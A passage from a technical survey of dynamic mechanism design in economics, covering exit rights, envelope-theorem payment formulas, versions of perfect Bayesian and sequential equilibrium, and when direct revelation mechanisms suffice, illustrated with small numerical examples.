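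| Months of work | Expected bonus | Cost of effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| One | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The agent does best to shirk in both months. Once he has shirked in the first, working in the second raises his expected bonus by only 1 and still costs him 3. If the principal assumes that he will shirk at most once, she wrongly concludes that he will work in both months.

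An agent who can quit can also deviate by shirking first and then leaving. Suppose the principal raises the bonus to 12.5. Working in both months is now worth 5.25 to the developer and shirking in both is worth 5, so he works. Suppose she also offers 5.5 to anyone who leaves after the first month. A developer who has worked turns this down, because he expects 11.25 − 3 = 8.25 from staying. But the developer can now shirk for the first month and take the 5.5, which is more than the 5.25 he gets from working in both. A principal who considers only developers who have worked will miss this deviation.

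Kwon calls it an "on-path single deviation" when an agent deviates once and then does what the principal expects of him. Checking only these deviations is enough in two cases:

- The agents observe the underlying condition of the project every period, and past actions matter for the future only through that condition. If the developer could see after a month whether his prototype was good, and reported this, the mechanism could advise him not to bother with a bad one. Shirking once and then following the advice would already include the second month of shirking.
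- The agents have no private signals and can deviate only by doing less than they should. A deviation must also leave them more optimistic than the principal, and effort must be worth more when conditions are better. A researcher who secretly skips an experiment, for example, is less discouraged by the lack of results than his funder, so he has more reason to work next time.

The second case depends on the agents' future payoffs under the mechanism, so it can be checked only after the principal has worked out a candidate. Kwon notes that many existing models of experimentation and careers fall under it.

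Outside these cases, Kwon gives a condition that compares the intended behaviour with whole plans of deviation, starting from every history in which the agent has behaved as intended. It splits future payoffs by the project's underlying state, and a deviation changes only the probabilities that the agent attaches to each state. The principal therefore needs to know only the intended strategies, though she still has to consider every possible plan of deviation. The condition is always necessary, and it is sufficient if payoffs in the distant future carry little weight.

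### How the payoff rises with the state

When states vary continuously, even single lies are too numerous to check one by one. The usual approach starts from how quickly an agent's payoff rises with his state. In the earlier one-period menu, a buyer with value v pays v²/2 for a probability v of receiving the item. His payoff is also v²/2, which rises at rate v, his probability of receiving the item. If his value rises slightly, he gains that increase multiplied by the probability he was already buying. He also adjusts his choice slightly, but this barely affects his payoff because the old choice was optimal.

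By the envelope theorem, the allocation determines the buyer's payoff at every value once we know the payoff at the lowest value. The allocation therefore also determines the payments, up to a constant.

Pavan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2014, extend the theorem to many periods. The current state now has an additional effect, because it changes the likely states in later periods. If Iₜ,ₖ is the amount by which a small rise in the state in period t raises the state in period k, and uₖ is the agent's payoff in period k before payments, then in an incentive-compatible mechanism

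dVₜ/dsₜ = E[ Σₖ Iₜ,ₖ × ∂uₖ/∂sₖ ],

where the sum runs from period t to period T and Iₜ,ₜ = 1. Suppose a service is worth s to a subscriber this month and s/2 plus a random amount next month. If he is certain to use it in both months, his payoff rises at the rate 1 + ½ = 1.5.

The formula is necessary for honesty but not sufficient, because it compares only neighbouring states. Pavan and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the case where checking single deviations is enough. It requires an agent's payoff to rise faster with his true state when he reports a higher state. The condition isn't necessary, and they do not expect a tight characterisation, because an agent's reports affect many decisions at once.

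In their profit-maximising mechanisms, the participation constraint binds only in the first period, because the principal can take a large enough bond from the agents at the start to keep them from leaving later. If agents have the right to leave with a refund, the principal can no longer do this.

Exit also changes the formula itself. Suppose the subscriber can cancel for free before the second month, and that the random amount is uniform between 0 and 1. If s = 0.4 and the second month costs 0.7, he stays with probability one half, so his payoff rises at the rate 1 + ½ × ½ = 1.25. If the second month costs 0.9, he stays with probability 0.3 and the rate is 1.15. In general, the sum has to end at L, the last period before he leaves:

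dVₜ/dsₜ = E[ Σₖ₌ₜᴸ Iₜ,ₖ × ∂uₖ/∂sₖ ].

For an agent who leaves immediately, the rate is zero, because his exit payment does not depend on his state.

This is close to the necessary condition that Zhang and Zhu derive, and it creates a circular problem. The principal can't just choose an allocation and use the formula to calculate the payments, as she could without exit, because she first has to know when each agent will leave, and that depends on the payments.

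Zhang and Zhu also write that the envelope theorem cannot be used because staying or leaving is a discrete choice. This seems too strong. The difficulty is the circularity rather than the discrete choice, because Milgrom and Segal's 2002 version of the theorem allows any set of choices. A discrete choice produces a kink at the state where the agent switches from leaving to staying, but his payoff at any other state is still the sum of the rates at lower states.

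### Exit thresholds

The problem becomes easier if the principal knows that only agents with low states will want to leave. She can then describe the departures in each period by a single threshold, below which agents leave.

Zhang and Zhu give conditions for this in their one-agent paper. Let χₜ(s) be the agent's expected gain from stopping one period later, leaving aside the payment ρₜ that depends only on the date on which he stops. Their recursion implies that his total gain from continuing is

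Dₜ(s) = χₜ(s) + ρₜ₊₁ − ρₜ + E[max{0, Dₜ₊₁(s′)}].

The last term is the value of being able to continue again next period. Suppose that χₜ never falls as the state rises, and that a higher state today makes higher states more likely tomorrow. Then, by backward induction, Dₜ never falls as the state rises either, so if an agent in some state wants to stop, so does an agent in any lower state. Assuming also that every state is always possible helps make the threshold unique. The principal can choose ρₜ so that Dₜ is zero at the threshold she wants.

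These conditions are sufficient for a threshold rule, but not necessary. In Zhang and Zhu's example, a more productive worker gains more from staying. The assumption would fail for a streaming service whose heaviest viewers had already watched most of the catalogue and so gained least from another month. It also depends partly on the mechanism, because χₜ includes the payments that depend on the agent's reports, so the principal has to check the assumption again after choosing those payments. Zhang and Zhu also study honesty without this assumption, but finding the best mechanism exactly is generally too hard, so they relax the problem and estimate how much an agent could gain by deviating from the approximate solution.

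### One exit payment for several groups

In their later paper, Zhang and Zhu let the principal try to induce agents to leave in several separate ranges of states. A streaming firm might want to lose its lightest and heaviest viewers and keep those in between. But it has to offer the same exit payment to everyone with the same record. If we plot the value of staying against the state, the exit payment is a horizontal line, and agents leave wherever the curve lies below it.

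The principal can therefore get the pattern she wants only if staying is worth the same at every boundary between leaving and staying. Suppose staying is worth 2 to a viewer at the lower boundary and 5 to a viewer at the upper boundary. A payment of 2 would not persuade the heavy viewers near the upper boundary to leave, and a payment of 5 would also drive out some of the viewers the firm wants to keep. Under Zhang and Zhu's conditions for this case, every boundary state must bring the same expected payoff in the current period, and every state the principal wants to keep must bring at least as much. If the principal already knows which range each agent is in, for example from data on how much he watches, she can instead offer each range its own payment.

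If the agent's state can take any value in a range, only one exit payment produces a given boundary between staying and leaving. In the buyer example, any refund strictly between 2 and 10 makes him return the good when it is worth 2 and keep it when it is worth 10. If the good could be worth anything from 2 to 10 and the seller wanted returns below 6, only a refund of 6 would work. Zhang and Zhu prove this uniqueness for given actions, payments and departures. The result requires a state in which the agent is indifferent between staying and leaving. If he strictly prefers to stay in every state, a slightly different exit payment works just as well.

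To construct the other payments, they add up the rates from the envelope formula. Let q_L(a, v) be the rate for an agent in state v who takes action a now and stays through period L. Starting from a reference state s₀, define

Mₜ(s) = max_L ∫ q_L(σ(v), v) dv,

with the integral running from s₀ to s, where σ(v) is the action meant for state v. The principal then sets payments so that an honest agent's expected payoff in period t is Mₜ(s) − E[Mₜ₊₁(s′)]. Over the remaining periods, the later terms cancel, and an agent who stays to the end expects exactly Mₜ(s).

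If the principal wants everyone to stay, she can use the lowest state as the reference. M is then zero for an agent in that state, and an exit payment of zero leaves him indifferent between staying and leaving. Agents in higher states will also stay if they are already willing to choose the intended actions, the expected payoff in each period never falls with the state, and high states tend to be followed by high states.

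Whether they are willing depends on what Zhang and Zhu call the constrained monotone condition. For any two states s and s′ it requires

max_L ∫ q_L(σ(v), v) dv ≥ max_L ∫ q_L(σ(s′), v) dv,

with both integrals running from s′ to s. The left side adds up the rates when each state gets its own action, and the right side does so when every state gets the action meant for s′. In the one-period menu, let s′ = 0.4 and s = 0.6. The left side is the integral of v, which is 0.10, and the right side is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The difference of 0.02 is what a buyer with value 0.6 would lose by choosing the option meant for 0.4.

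Zhang and Zhu prove that the condition is sufficient when every agent who is supposed to leave is indifferent between leaving and staying. Staying to the end is then always one of an agent's best plans, so the principal can use the envelope formula as if nobody left, which removes the circularity.

Indifference is a demanding requirement. If agents are indifferent throughout a range of states, their payoffs from staying cannot depend on their states. The best menu for the buyer does not meet this requirement, because L strictly prefers the refund of 10 when the good is worth 2 to him. The seller could restore indifference by also letting him stay, receive nothing and be paid 10, as in the replacement argument of the previous section. The employees offered severance are not indifferent either, and the firm would need a similar option for those who dislike their work.

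The theorem also assumes that some payments and exit payments make the intended actions and departures optimal, with agents who leave indifferent between leaving and staying. Read literally, it therefore does not prove that such payments exist. It is useful in practice because it gives formulas for them.

The constrained monotone condition is necessary under a different assumption, which Zhang and Zhu call maximum-sensitive obedience and describe as fairly stringent. It requires that the planned leaving date that is best for the agent also be the one for which his payoff rises fastest with his state. Suppose higher states are better in every period and tend to persist, as with the subscriber. Each additional period he plans to stay then makes his payoff rise faster with his state, so it rises fastest if he stays to the end. The assumption therefore requires that staying to the end be the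 best plan for anyone who stays today, which rules out a subscriber who plans to enjoy one good month and then cancel.

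## What perfect Bayesian equilibrium adds to the argument

The incentive conditions in the previous section apply to one agent at a time, holding the others' behaviour fixed. But when several agents share an enterprise, one may stay only because of what the others would do if he left. Forges's proof for Nash equilibrium reproduces such outcomes whether or not the others would really do it.

### A threat to leave

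Two agents share a project. Agent 1 decides first whether to stay. If he stays, both carry on. If he leaves, agent 2 sees this and either continues alone or leaves too.

| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 2 | 1 |
| Only agent 1 leaves | 3 | 1 |
| Both leave | 0 | 0 |

Suppose agent 2 plans to leave if agent 1 does. Agent 1 then gets 2 by staying and 0 by leaving, so he stays. The plan doesn't lower agent 2's payoff, because he never has to carry it out, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if agent 1 did leave, agent 2 would get 1 by staying and 0 by leaving, so he would stay. If agent 1 foresees this, he leaves and gets 3.

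Forges's theorem still covers the Nash equilibrium. The mediator advises agent 1 to stay and would advise agent 2 to leave if agent 1 left. Agent 2 counts as obedient because he never receives that advice, although he would ignore it if he did.

The principal can get the same outcome honestly by charging agent 1 an exit fee of 1. Leaving then gives him 3 − 1 = 2, the same as staying, so he stays if indifferent agents do what the principal prefers. With a slightly higher fee, he strictly prefers to stay. In either case he never pays the fee, because he stays.

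Subgame perfection is enough to detect the empty threat here. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can be treated as a separate game, and the play after agent 1's exit is such a part. Manea points out in *14.126 Game Theory* that subgame perfection has no force when payoffs depend on private information that the players have from the start. The players then do not know each other's types, so nobody can analyse the rest of the game separately without first specifying what they believe.

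### When the agent who leaves knows more

Now suppose the project is good with probability 0.9 and bad otherwise, and only agent 1 knows which. Continuing alone gives agent 2 a payoff of 1 if the project is good and −1 if it is bad. The other payoffs stay the same, so agent 1's payoffs do not depend on the project's quality. If agent 2 thinks the project is good with probability p, his expected payoff from continuing alone is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and he leaves if p is below one half.

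This game has a PBE in which agent 1 always stays. His exit is off the equilibrium path, so agent 2 can hold any belief p after it. If p is 0.2, for example, agent 2 expects −0.6 from continuing and leaves. Agent 2's threat to leave is now credible, and the principal needs no exit fee.

There is also a PBE in which agent 1 always leaves. His exit is then on path and reveals nothing, so p remains 0.9. Agent 2 expects 0.8 from continuing alone and does so, and agent 1 gets 3.

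The rules and payoffs are the same in both equilibria, but agent 2 would draw different conclusions from an exit. The conclusion in the first equilibrium is rather arbitrary, since agent 1 gains just as much by abandoning a good project as a bad one. PBE still allows it. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that attributes surprises to rare mistakes, also allows it, because agent 1 might be more likely to leave by mistake when the project is bad.

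A principal who does not want to depend on agent 2's pessimism can set the fee slightly above 1. Agent 1 then gets less than 2 by leaving, even if agent 2 continues, so he stays in every PBE. She would not have found this fee by using the revelation principle, which preserves only one chosen equilibrium.

### What an unexpected exit may reveal

Agent 2's pessimism makes some sense because agent 1 knows the quality. Suppose instead that neither agent knows it. Under weak PBE, which places no restrictions on off-path beliefs, agent 2 may still conclude from the exit that the project is bad.

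*Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) ranks several versions of PBE by strictness. The least strict, weak PBE, does not even guarantee subgame perfection. For example, if two agents remain after a surprise exit and must decide simultaneously whether to stay, weak PBE allows one to leave because he believes the other is leaving, even though the other's strategy is to stay.

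Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, add a condition called "no signaling what you don't know". If an agent could not tell two situations apart when he deviated, his deviation must not change how likely others think one is relative to the other. So when agent 1 does not know the project's quality, agent 2 must still believe after agent 1 leaves that a good project is nine times as likely as a bad one. Agent 2 then continues alone, so the threat fails.

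In between, agent 1 may know something about the quality. Suppose he privately sees a test result that is correct 80% of the time. After a bad result, the project is still good with probability

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

At worst, agent 2 can infer from the exit that agent 1 saw a bad result, so p cannot fall below 0.69. With a test that is correct 95% of the time, p can fall to 0.32.

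| What agent 1 knows | Lowest p under weak PBE | Lowest p under Fudenberg and Tirole's condition | Can the threat work under that condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quality | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A 95% accurate test result | 0 | 0.32 | Yes |
| An 80% accurate test result | 0 | 0.69 | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.90 | No |

For the threat to work, the test must be at least 90% accurate. Under weak PBE, it works in all four cases.

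Most economists take their definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium from Fudenberg and Tirole. It covers finite games in which everyone sees all actions and the agents' types are independent. In these games, beliefs about an agent's type respond only to his own actions. If a third agent privately knew his costs, agent 1's exit could not change agent 2's beliefs about those costs.

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium: Consistency Conditions for Practical Definitions* (Watson, 2025) extends this kind of restriction to games with correlated types or infinitely many actions. Its condition, plain consistency, requires a surprised player to keep his beliefs about what the surprise concerns separate from his other beliefs, if he previously considered the two independent. He must still use Bayes' rule for any part where it applies.

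For a class of games that includes the shared project, Watson derives a formula for the resulting beliefs. Agent 2 first revises his view of agent 1's strategy. For each strategy he considers possible, he then applies Bayes' rule to the original probability of 0.9. If he thinks that agent 1 leaves only bad projects with probability 0.6 and leaves every project with probability 0.4, he gets

p = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36,

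and he leaves. If agent 1 does not know the quality, he cannot follow a strategy of leaving only bad projects, so p stays at 0.9.

In these examples, plain consistency has the same effect as Fudenberg and Tirole's condition. But plain consistency applies to each player's beliefs separately, so two agents who see the same exit may draw different conclusions from it, whereas Fudenberg and Tirole mainly consider beliefs that all players share.

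It is debatable whether a good definition should impose such restrictions. Merotto and Wolitzky give an example with three firms that each decide whether to invest. A firm earns the number of investing firms minus 1.5 if it invests, and zero otherwise. Firms A and B choose simultaneously, and C chooses after seeing only B's choice. All three invest in equilibrium.

Suppose B unexpectedly stays out. C would gain 0.5 by investing if A had invested and lose 0.5 if A had not. Under Fudenberg and Tirole's condition, C must still believe that A invested, because B did not know what A was doing. Merotto and Wolitzky object that C might suspect a shock that hit both firms, and their version of PBE permits this suspicion. By the same reasoning, agent 2 might suspect that whatever drove agent 1 out had also damaged the project, even if agent 1 knew nothing of the damage.

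In the investment game, the choice of PBE definition affects only what C does after B's deviation, because B earns zero by staying out whatever C does. In the shared project, the choice determines whether the principal needs an exit fee. Applied papers often leave the definition vague. Watson looked at ten articles from 2022 and 2023 in the five leading general economics journals, all on games in which one player sends or arranges information for others. One did not formally define the PBE it used, and seven did not analyse the complete game.

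Watson also finds a gap in Myerson's 1983 work on principals with private information. Myerson checks obedience by averaging over the recommendations an agent expects, so the check leaves out any that the agent thought impossible, such as the advice to leave after agent 1's exit.

### What the proof has to carry over

To replicate a Nash equilibrium, the direct mechanism has to produce the same outcomes and leave no agent with a better plan at the start. For a PBE, the proof has to carry over more:

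- **Strategies**, including what each agent does after exits that should never happen.
- **Beliefs** in all these situations.
- **Optimality** of every choice given those beliefs, after surprises as well as on path.

In the shared project with known quality, this is easy. Agent 1 reports the quality confidentially to the mediator, who advises him to stay. If he leaves, the mediator advises agent 2 to leave, whatever agent 1 reported. We can again give agent 2 the belief p = 0.2, so he obeys. Agent 1's report affects nothing, so he has no incentive to lie.

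Beliefs are harder to assign when one situation in the direct mechanism corresponds to several in the original. Suppose that in the original mechanism agent 2 would have received one of two letters after an exit. He would have set p at 0.2 after the first letter and 0.4 after the second, and left in both cases. In the direct mechanism, he hears only the advice to leave. If this happened on path, his new belief would be the average of the two old ones, weighted by how likely each letter was, but Bayes' rule doesn't give these weights off path.

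The missing weights do not affect agent 2's choice, since every weighted average of 0.2 and 0.4 is below one half. But the chosen version of PBE must also allow the new belief. A strict version requires an explanation of how the surprise could have happened, and the direct mechanism has fewer messages with which to construct one. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that adding messages can enlarge the set of beliefs that count as consistent after a surprise. A belief that supported the old equilibrium may therefore be unavailable in the direct mechanism.

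### Public and private histories

This difficulty does not arise in Zhang and Zhu's model because states, actions and departures become public after each period and the agents' shocks are independent. An agent can therefore calculate the probabilities of another agent's next state from that agent's last state and the public record of actions, and his private information would not improve the forecast.

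This remains true after an unexpected exit. Each agent's rewards also do not depend on other agents' states, so what the departed agent knew has no direct effect on those who stay. The proof of the revelation theorem could therefore compare payoffs without keeping track of beliefs.

Zhang and Zhu also argue that in an obedient equilibrium the agents' past actions reveal their past states. This argument is weaker, because two states may call for the same action, and an agent who has disobeyed may have taken an action meant for a state he was not in. Publishing the states solves both problems, although the formal definition conditions beliefs only on the record of actions.

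Publication would also change the outcome of the shared project. If agent 2 learned the quality before deciding whether to continue alone, he would continue with a good project and leave a bad one. Agent 1 would then stay with bad projects and abandon good ones, getting 3 when she left. The threat would work only one time in ten, so the principal would need her exit fee again.

When histories are private, agents have to form beliefs about much more. Suppose agent 1 learns one of two possible states in each of three months, reports each one to a mediator and then unexpectedly leaves. There are 8 possible sequences of states and 8 of reports, so agent 2 has to assign probabilities to 64 combinations, even before considering the advice agent 1 received. He can't rule out lies just because honesty was part of the equilibrium, since agent 1 deviated from it by leaving.

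### A general theorem that assumes the beliefs

*A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Tian, 2026) states a dynamic revelation principle for a much wider class of models. Agents' private information may be correlated, one agent's payoff may depend on what another knows, and the horizon may be infinite. In each period, agents learn their private information and send messages, and the mechanism publicly announces an allocation and payments. The agents then privately choose actions, which may differ from the prescribed ones and can affect what everyone learns later.

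The equilibrium concept is joint perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In every period, both before an agent sends his message and after he hears the announcement, his plan must be at least as good as any other, including plans that combine false messages with disobedience. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule on path, but off path they only have to be consistent with what the agent has observed and what the model makes possible. This is close to weak PBE, so an agent may treat even an uninformed colleague's exit as bad news.

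Tian's theorem holds that some mechanism can implement a given plan of allocations and actions in perfect Bayesian equilibrium if and only if a direct mechanism can do so with agents reporting honestly. As in Townsend's variant, each agent reports his whole private history in every period, but here that history includes his own past actions. As in the earlier proofs, the direct mechanism simulates the messages agents would have sent in the original one.

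The theorem has two assumptions. The first is technical: expected payoffs are finite, best plans exist, and payoffs in the distant future matter little.

The proof relies mainly on the second condition, which requires that the direct mechanism have beliefs under which each agent makes the same forecasts as in the corresponding situation under the old mechanism. The forecasts must match on and off path, and for every deviation the agent might consider. Any deviation then has the same expected payoff as its counterpart in the old mechanism, which was unprofitable. The theorem therefore proves that optimality after surprises carries over if beliefs do, but it assumes that they do.

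Tian also breaks the second assumption down into four conditions that together are sufficient:

- The next period's states and signals depend on earlier private information only through its most recent values, although they may depend on the whole history of allocations and public observations.
- The agents' beliefs agree in corresponding situations.
- Every deviation in the direct mechanism has a counterpart in the old one that leads to the same allocations, payments, disclosures and actions.
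- Situations that correspond in one period lead to situations that correspond in the next.

These are easier to check, but the second condition is again an assumption about beliefs, so anyone who applies the theorem has to construct suitable beliefs for their mechanism. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem for conditional probability PBE, the version Merotto and Wolitzky favour, requires no such assumption but covers only finite games.

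Because Tian's mechanisms announce the prescribed allocation to everyone, they also exclude some of the mediators discussed earlier. In Makris and Renou's example, player 1 got 2.5 on average because player 2 did not know what the mediator had recommended to player 1. If the recommendation were public, player 2 would choose R whenever the mediator recommended B, and that outcome could not be achieved.

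The periods in Tian's theorem have no separate step in which agents decide whether to stay. One could treat leaving as one of the private actions, as in Forges's model, and let a later public observation reveal it. But the payments for each period are fixed before the agents act, so the principal could charge a departing agent only in the next period and could not charge for an exit in the last period. Splitting each period in two, as for the mediator model, would solve this, but the assumption about beliefs would then also have to cover what the remaining agents conclude from every unexpected exit.

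## Several agents and the need for an extra message

In a direct mechanism, the mediator tells agents only what to do. When there are several agents, these messages may be too few to make a threat credible, so the principal can fail to achieve outcomes that a richer mechanism would achieve. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this for sequential equilibrium, which is stricter than PBE. They also show that adding one extra message solves the problem, and that the problem doesn't arise under a more permissive version of PBE.

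### Beliefs as limits of small mistakes

Kreps and Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982. As in PBE, every choice must be optimal given the agent's beliefs, on and off path, but the off-path beliefs are derived differently. If each player takes every available action with at least some small probability at every decision, if only by mistake, then no situation has probability zero and Bayes' rule gives a belief in all of them. The beliefs in a sequential equilibrium must be the limits of beliefs calculated this way as the mistakes become rarer.

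Take the shared project of the previous section, which is good with probability 0.9. If agent 1 knows its quality and is 36 times as likely to leave a bad project by mistake as a good one, agent 2 should believe after an exit that the project is good with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 36) = 0.2.

The result is the same no matter how rare the mistakes are, and the definition allows any ratio. But mistakes at different decisions must be independent, and an agent must be equally likely to make a given mistake in any two situations he cannot tell apart.

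Sugaya and Wolitzky treat the mediator as a player who can make mistakes, so an agent who receives surprising advice can attribute it to a mistake by the mediator.

### A threat that direct communication cannot support

Their main example has two agents, a mediator and three periods:

1. Agent 1 secretly chooses A, B or C.
2. Agent 1 privately sees a signal, which is n or p with equal probability, and reports his choice and the signal to the mediator. The mediator then chooses A or B.
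3. Agent 2 and the mediator learn whether the mediator's choice differed from agent 1's. Agent 2 then decides whether to punish agent 1.

Agent 1 gains 1 if the two choices differ, loses 1 if agent 2 punishes him, and loses 3 if he chose C:

| Agent 1's choice | Payoff without punishment | Payoff with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the mediator's | 0 | −1 |
| The other one of A and B | 1 | 0 |
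| C | −2 | −3 |

Punishing lowers agent 2's payoff by 1, unless agent 1 chose C and saw p, in which case agent 2 loses nothing. Agent 2 is therefore willing to punish only if he is certain that both are true.

The principal wants agent 1 and the mediator to choose A together half the time and B together the other half, with no punishment. Agent 1 then gets 0. The principal still needs the threat of punishment, because without it agent 1 could pick A or B at random and get ½ on average.

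This outcome is easy to achieve in Nash equilibrium with direct communication. The mediator advises agent 1 to choose A or B with equal probability, makes the same choice itself, and advises agent 2 to punish if agent 1's choice differs. Agent 1 cannot get more than 0 by disobeying, and agent 2 never has to punish. But for a sequential equilibrium, agent 2 must be certain, when told to punish, that agent 1 chose C and saw p.

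With direct communication, he cannot be. The mediator can never advise C, even by mistake, because agent 1 would not obey. So if agent 1 chose C, he did so by mistake after the mediator advised A or B. The mediator then has to find out whether agent 1 saw n or p, and only agent 1 can report this.

If a report of C and p led to punishment more often than a report of C and n, an agent 1 who had chosen C would always report n. To keep him honest, the mediator must recommend punishment equally often after both reports. But then agent 2 learns nothing about the signal from the recommendation, and he assigns a probability of at most ½ to C and p. He expects to lose at least ½ by punishing, so he refuses.

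The mediator could instead almost never recommend punishment after a report of C, so that honesty does no harm. But then agent 1 could pick A or B at random, falsely report C, and still get his ½.

### The free pass

Now give the mediator one more message for period 1, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call a "free pass". It amounts to a promise that agent 1's later reports will almost certainly not matter. The mediator sends it only by mistake. Let k be a large number, and suppose that mistakes occur at these rates:

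- The mediator sends the free pass instead of advice with probability 1/k.
- After a free pass, agent 1 picks A or B at random, but chooses C by mistake with probability 1/k.
- After a free pass, the mediator recommends no punishment, except that with probability 1/k it recommends punishment if agent 1 has reported C and p.
- Without a free pass, agent 1 takes each action that the mediator did not advise with probability 1/k⁴.

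In the limit, Agent 1 now has no reason to lie. Whatever he reports, he will be punished if he disobeys ordinary advice, and he will almost certainly not be punished if he has a free pass.

Agent 2 could hear the recommendation to punish for two reasons. Agent 1 may have disobeyed ordinary advice, which has a probability of order 1/k⁴. Or the mediator may have sent a free pass, after which agent 1 chose C and saw p, and the mediator erred again. This requires three mistakes, each with probability 1/k, so its probability is of order 1/k³.

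As k grows, the explanation with three mistakes becomes far more likely than the one with a single mistake. For k = 100, agent 2 is about 97% sure that agent 1 chose C and saw p, and for k = 1,000 he is about 99.7% sure. In the limit he is certain, so he is willing to punish, which makes the threat credible.

Sugaya and Wolitzky choose the rates to produce this belief. Sequential equilibrium does not require a reason for an agent to be so much more careless after a free pass.

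In this example, the principal could also use the advice "choose C" as the free pass. Agent 1 would understand this and not choose C. The mechanism would then send only recommended actions, but its equilibrium would not be obedient. This works whenever every agent always has an action that he would never willingly take. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example to four agents so that the principal also needs to use "choose C" literally, to punish another agent. In that game, no sequential equilibrium of the direct mechanism produces the intended outcome, whether or not the agents are honest and obedient.

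### Actions that no belief can justify

A principal can use codominated actions, a concept Myerson introduced in 1986, to work out what she can achieve without having to construct mistakes like these. An action is codominated in a given situation if no belief consistent with the agent's own information would make it optimal, assuming that all agents avoid codominated actions from then on. The principal can find these actions by working backwards from the last period.

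Gerardi and Myerson (2005) explain the idea for one-shot games in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*. An agent will never take a dominated action, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. He will also never take an action that is optimal only if somebody else takes a dominated one, and so on. Since one agent's action may be justified only by another's, the formal test applies to sets of actions. A set is codominated if, whenever a mediator recommends any of its actions with positive probability, at least one agent would gain by disobeying.

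In the example, C is codominated because it gives agent 1 at most −2, while A and B give him at least −1. Punishing is codominated if the two choices matched, because agent 1 cannot have chosen C in that case. If they differed, punishing is not codominated, because agent 1 may have chosen C and seen p. The belief that he chose C is allowed even though C is itself codominated, because the definition restricts only what agents will do from now on, and he may have chosen C by mistake.

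Myerson used codominated actions to characterise the outcomes of what he called sequential communication equilibrium, in which honest and obedient agents deal with a mediator that can make mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the same characterisation holds for sequential equilibrium. Their main results are:

- The principal can achieve an outcome in sequential equilibrium, using any messages she likes, if and only if it arises in an honest and obedient Nash equilibrium of a direct mechanism in which nobody takes a codominated action, even off path.
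- She can achieve all these outcomes by adding one extra message to each agent in each period. On path, the mediator never sends it.
- Without the extra message, she cannot achieve all of them in every game.

To find the achievable outcomes, the principal can therefore delete the codominated actions and look for Nash equilibria with direct communication among the remaining actions. The second step only requires solving a finite list of linear inequalities.

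To prove that one extra message is enough, Sugaya and Wolitzky combine the intended equilibrium with another one, which the mediator switches to only by mistake. Agents make mistakes much more often in the other equilibrium, so an agent who sees something unexpected concludes that the mediator has switched. In that equilibrium, an agent who receives the extra message believes that his later reports will almost certainly be ignored, so he reports even his own mistakes. The mediator bases its further mistakes on these reports. Sugaya and Wolitzky choose the probabilities so that, whichever recommendation an agent hears, his beliefs justify obeying it.

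### Conditional probability PBE

The standard revelation principle, without an extra message, does hold for conditional probability PBE. This concept uses a conditional probability system, which assigns a probability to any event A given any possible event B, even if B itself has probability zero. For any events A, B and C such that A is part of B and B is part of C, the system must satisfy

μ(A | B) × μ(B | C) = μ(A | C).

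If agent 1's exit from the shared project has probability zero, this rule does not determine what agent 2 believes immediately afterwards, but it does restrict his later beliefs. If he thinks after the exit that the project is good with probability 0.2, and then sees a good result from a test that is correct 80% of the time, Bayes' rule requires him to revise the probability to 0.5.

In a conditional probability PBE, all agents derive their beliefs from the same system of conditional probabilities. This system covers both the course of the game and the mediator's plan, and it must agree with the agents' strategies and the known probabilities of signals. Every report and action must be optimal given these beliefs.

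The free pass is unnecessary in conditional probability PBE because the mediator is modelled as choosing a complete plan at the start, which the agents do not see. In the example, an agent 1 who has chosen C by mistake can believe that the mediator had adopted a lenient plan, so he reports honestly. If he has instead picked the wrong one of A and B, he can believe that the mediator is following its usual plan and will have him punished. In sequential equilibrium, his mistakes are independent of the mediator's, so he can expect leniency only if the mediator has told him to expect it. In a 2019 draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the principle would also fail for conditional probability PBE if the mediator made independent mistakes at each step.

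Their proof uses Myerson's theorem to supply new beliefs for the direct mechanism, so it does not need to carry beliefs over from the old mechanism, a step that Tian's theorem has to assume. Myerson's theorem applies because the outcome of a conditional probability PBE meets its conditions. Every such PBE is a Nash equilibrium, and an agent who willingly takes an action in one has a belief that justifies it, so the action is not codominated.

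Sequential equilibrium and conditional probability PBE thus allow the same outcomes if the principal can choose the messages freely. The same is true of any version of PBE between the two in strictness, including several that require "no signaling what you don't know". The choice among these versions does affect which messages the principal needs.

The revelation principle also affects which equilibrium concepts other results cover. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) characterises the outcomes a designer can achieve by giving players additional information. Its method works for any equilibrium concept with a revelation principle, including two versions of PBE, but the paper leaves out sequential equilibrium because the principle fails for it.

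### A mediator that never errs

If agents regard the mediator as infallible, they must attribute every unexpected event to each other. Gerardi and Myerson show that direct communication can then be insufficient, even in a one-shot game.

In their example, one type of agent 1 would follow advice to choose a only if he thought that agent 2 was of a certain type with probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and advice to choose b only if that probability was between 1/9 and 1/3. In the direct mechanism, the mediator gives him either piece of advice only after agent 2 has made one particular false report, and then chooses between a and b at random. Both pieces of advice therefore lead him to the same belief, so he cannot be willing to follow both.

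Gerardi and Myerson solve this by giving agent 2 two extra messages, neither of which he sends in equilibrium. One leads to a and the other to b. If agent 2's types send them by mistake at suitable rates, agent 1's probability is 3/4 when he hears a and 1/4 when he hears b, and he obeys in both cases.

In one-shot games with at least three agents, the agents' mistakes can always replace the mediator's, and the principal loses nothing. With two agents, she may achieve less than she could with a fallible mediator. These difficulties arise only if some combinations of types are impossible. If every combination is possible, an honest agent never hears advice that has probability zero, so every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome.

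### When the principle holds, and whether exit qualifies

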